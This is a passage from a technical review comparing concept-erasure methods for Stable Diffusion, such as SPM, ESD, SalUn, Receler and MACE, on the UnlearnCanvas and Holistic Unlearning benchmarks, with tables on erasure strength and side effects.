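As expected, works by the same artist change most, but they remain close to the original model's versions. Van Gogh's *Café Terrace at Night* shares a word with the target's title, which should open SPM's gate at least a third of the way. It still scored higher than *Sunflowers*, which shares none, so the partly open gate did no obvious harm.

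A low SSCD score means that the new image is no longer a near-copy of the old one. The score doesn't identify what replaced the copy, and a loose imitation of the *Great Wave* might also score low. For copyright or privacy, removing the near-copy may be enough.

Both targets are also among the world's most famous paintings, and their titles identify them exactly. SPM needs a name or description to train on, so a private photograph that the model memorised from a web page would be harder to erase, because its owner may not know which prompt makes the model reproduce it.

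### UnlearnCanvas: styles and objects with known answers

Except for Moon and colleagues' scores, every score so far comes from researchers who were comparing their own erasure method with others. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) tested SPM more neutrally in *UnlearnCanvas*. They had no stake in SPM, although four of them also developed SalUn, one of the nine methods they compared.

Their benchmark addresses the problem that classifiers used in style tests are bad at recognising styles. They collected 20 photographs for each of 20 kinds of object and used an image-editing service to redraw every photograph in 60 styles. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures and trained a classifier that recognises the styles with 98% accuracy. Finally, they used each method to erase one style or object at a time.

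The table shows how often the classifier still recognised the erased concept, then its accuracy on other concepts of the same kind, then on concepts of the other kind. For example, if the erased concept is a style, the last number is the accuracy on objects.

| | Style erased, % | Object erased, % |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1.42 / 80.97 / 93.96 | 7.85 / 55.78 / 44.23 |
| UCE | 1.60 / 60.22 / 47.71 | 5.69 / 39.35 / 34.67 |
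| Concept Ablation | 39.18 / 96.01 / 92.70 | 53.33 / 90.11 / 81.97 |
| SalUn | 13.74 / 90.39 / 95.08 | 13.09 / 96.35 / 99.59 |
| SPM | 39.06 / 92.39 / 84.33 | 28.75 / 90.79 / 81.65 |

SPM again preserves well and erases weakly, but the objects it should erase still appear in 29% of images, compared with 95% in MapRoute's test. In the *DyME* rerun with five targets, they appeared in about 15%. The 95% is therefore an outlier, and it probably reflects the setup of MapRoute's test more than a general inability to erase objects.

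Undertraining probably doesn't explain SPM's result in *UnlearnCanvas*, which reports a running time of 29,700 seconds (8.25 hours) for SPM, compared with 1.7 hours for ESD and 11 minutes for SalUn. SPM might have erased more of the styles at doubled strength. The benchmark's base model is a fine-tuned derivative of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the team could have tested transfer directly by loading erasers trained on the original model. Instead, they erased concepts from the fine-tuned model.

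A harder task was to erase one combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other objects in Van Gogh's style. SPM left the combination in 54% of images. It kept only 41% of other objects in the same style, 36% of the same objects in other styles and 68% of unrelated images. SalUn left the combination in slightly more images, 58%, but kept 62%, 71% and 87% of these three groups, respectively.

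SPM's 68% on unrelated images is surprisingly low, and its gate may be the cause. If the target was the phrase "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style", then the unrelated prompt "An image of cats in Picasso style" contains five of its eight words. The gate would open to at least 63% for every prompt built on that template. An operator could avoid this by giving the gate only the distinctive words.

Zhang and colleagues also erased six styles one after another. With each erasure, other content was generally less well preserved, and some styles erased earlier came back. Prompts written to bring back an erased concept made all nine methods, including SPM, less effective.

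### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark: similar adapters on realistic prompts

Moon and colleagues compare seven existing methods and propose none of their own. They leave out SPM but include Receler and MACE, which also train adapters. They erased 33 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5: ten celebrities, ten styles, ten characters and three kinds of unsafe content. For each concept, a language model wrote about 10,000 varied prompts, whereas most tests use a handful of templates.

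The benchmark also has a demanding test for unwanted side effects. For each target, it takes the 100 words from the WordNet dictionary that CLIP places closest to the target and checks whether the edited model can still draw them. In the table, the first number is the percentage of images that still contain the target, and the second is the percentage of images for related words that are still correct.

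| | Unedited model | Receler | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 62.8 / 48.2 | 0.8 / 23.0 | 0.2 / 24.1 |
| Styles | 63.8 / 69.8 | 3.8 / 33.7 | 19.6 / 46.9 |
| Characters | 68.3 / 57.8 | 2.6 / 37.1 | 5.0 / 38.3 |
| Unsafe content | 64.7 / 60.9 | 27.2 / 32.7 | 34.4 / 13.3 |

Receler, a small adapter, removes characters and styles very well, even when prompts are long and realistic. But it also destroys much of the model's ability to draw similar things. After Pikachu was erased, the model drew a recognisable banana in one image out of ten with Receler and four with MACE, compared with eight for the unedited model. For yellow birds, the count fell from ten out of ten to one with Receler and seven with MACE. The erasers had apparently learned to suppress yellow things along with Pikachu.

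A gate should prevent this kind of damage, because the prompt "a photo of banana" doesn't mention Pikachu. Receler has no gate and runs on every prompt. SPM's gate depends on CLIP similarity and might still open on these prompts, because the benchmark's words were chosen for being close to the target in CLIP.

The benchmark also includes prompts that name both a target and something to keep, which Receler's original tests never did. A vision-language model checked the images for the other things each prompt named. It found 49.7% of them on average with Receler, the lowest share of all seven methods, compared with 56.4% for the unedited model and 56.6% for MACE. Training Receler to act only where the target appears evidently wasn't enough to protect the rest of the scene.

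The scores for characters and styles are rough because the vision-language model that detects them is right only about 83% of the time, but the large gaps between methods are still informative.

*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that runs twelve erasure methods on a common base model, usually Stable Diffusion 1.4, with nine shared measures. It includes MACE and ESD but not SPM. Researchers can add methods without changing the core code, so SPM could be put through the same tests as the other methods. The library also saves the full settings of every run, so readers would not have to infer from decimals which results a team had copied.

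### Evidence by task and claim

The table covers SPM and names another adapter where only that adapter has scores. "Measured" means that someone has published scores, good or bad. For gating, it also requires a comparison with the gate switched off, since a score with the gate on doesn't show what the gate contributed. The evidence for transferring style erasers and for combining nudity with another target is an overview illustration by Lyu and colleagues, in which erasers for Van Gogh's style and nudity run together on a new model.

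| Target | Combined | Transferred | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Measured | Shown in samples | Measured |
| Objects | Measured | Shown in samples | Untested |
| People | Measured | Untested | Untested (measured for GLoCE) |
| Styles | Measured | Shown in samples | Untested |
| Nudity | Shown in samples | Shown in samples (measured for EraseAnything) | Untested (measured for GRACE) |
| Memorised pictures | Measured | Untested | Untested |
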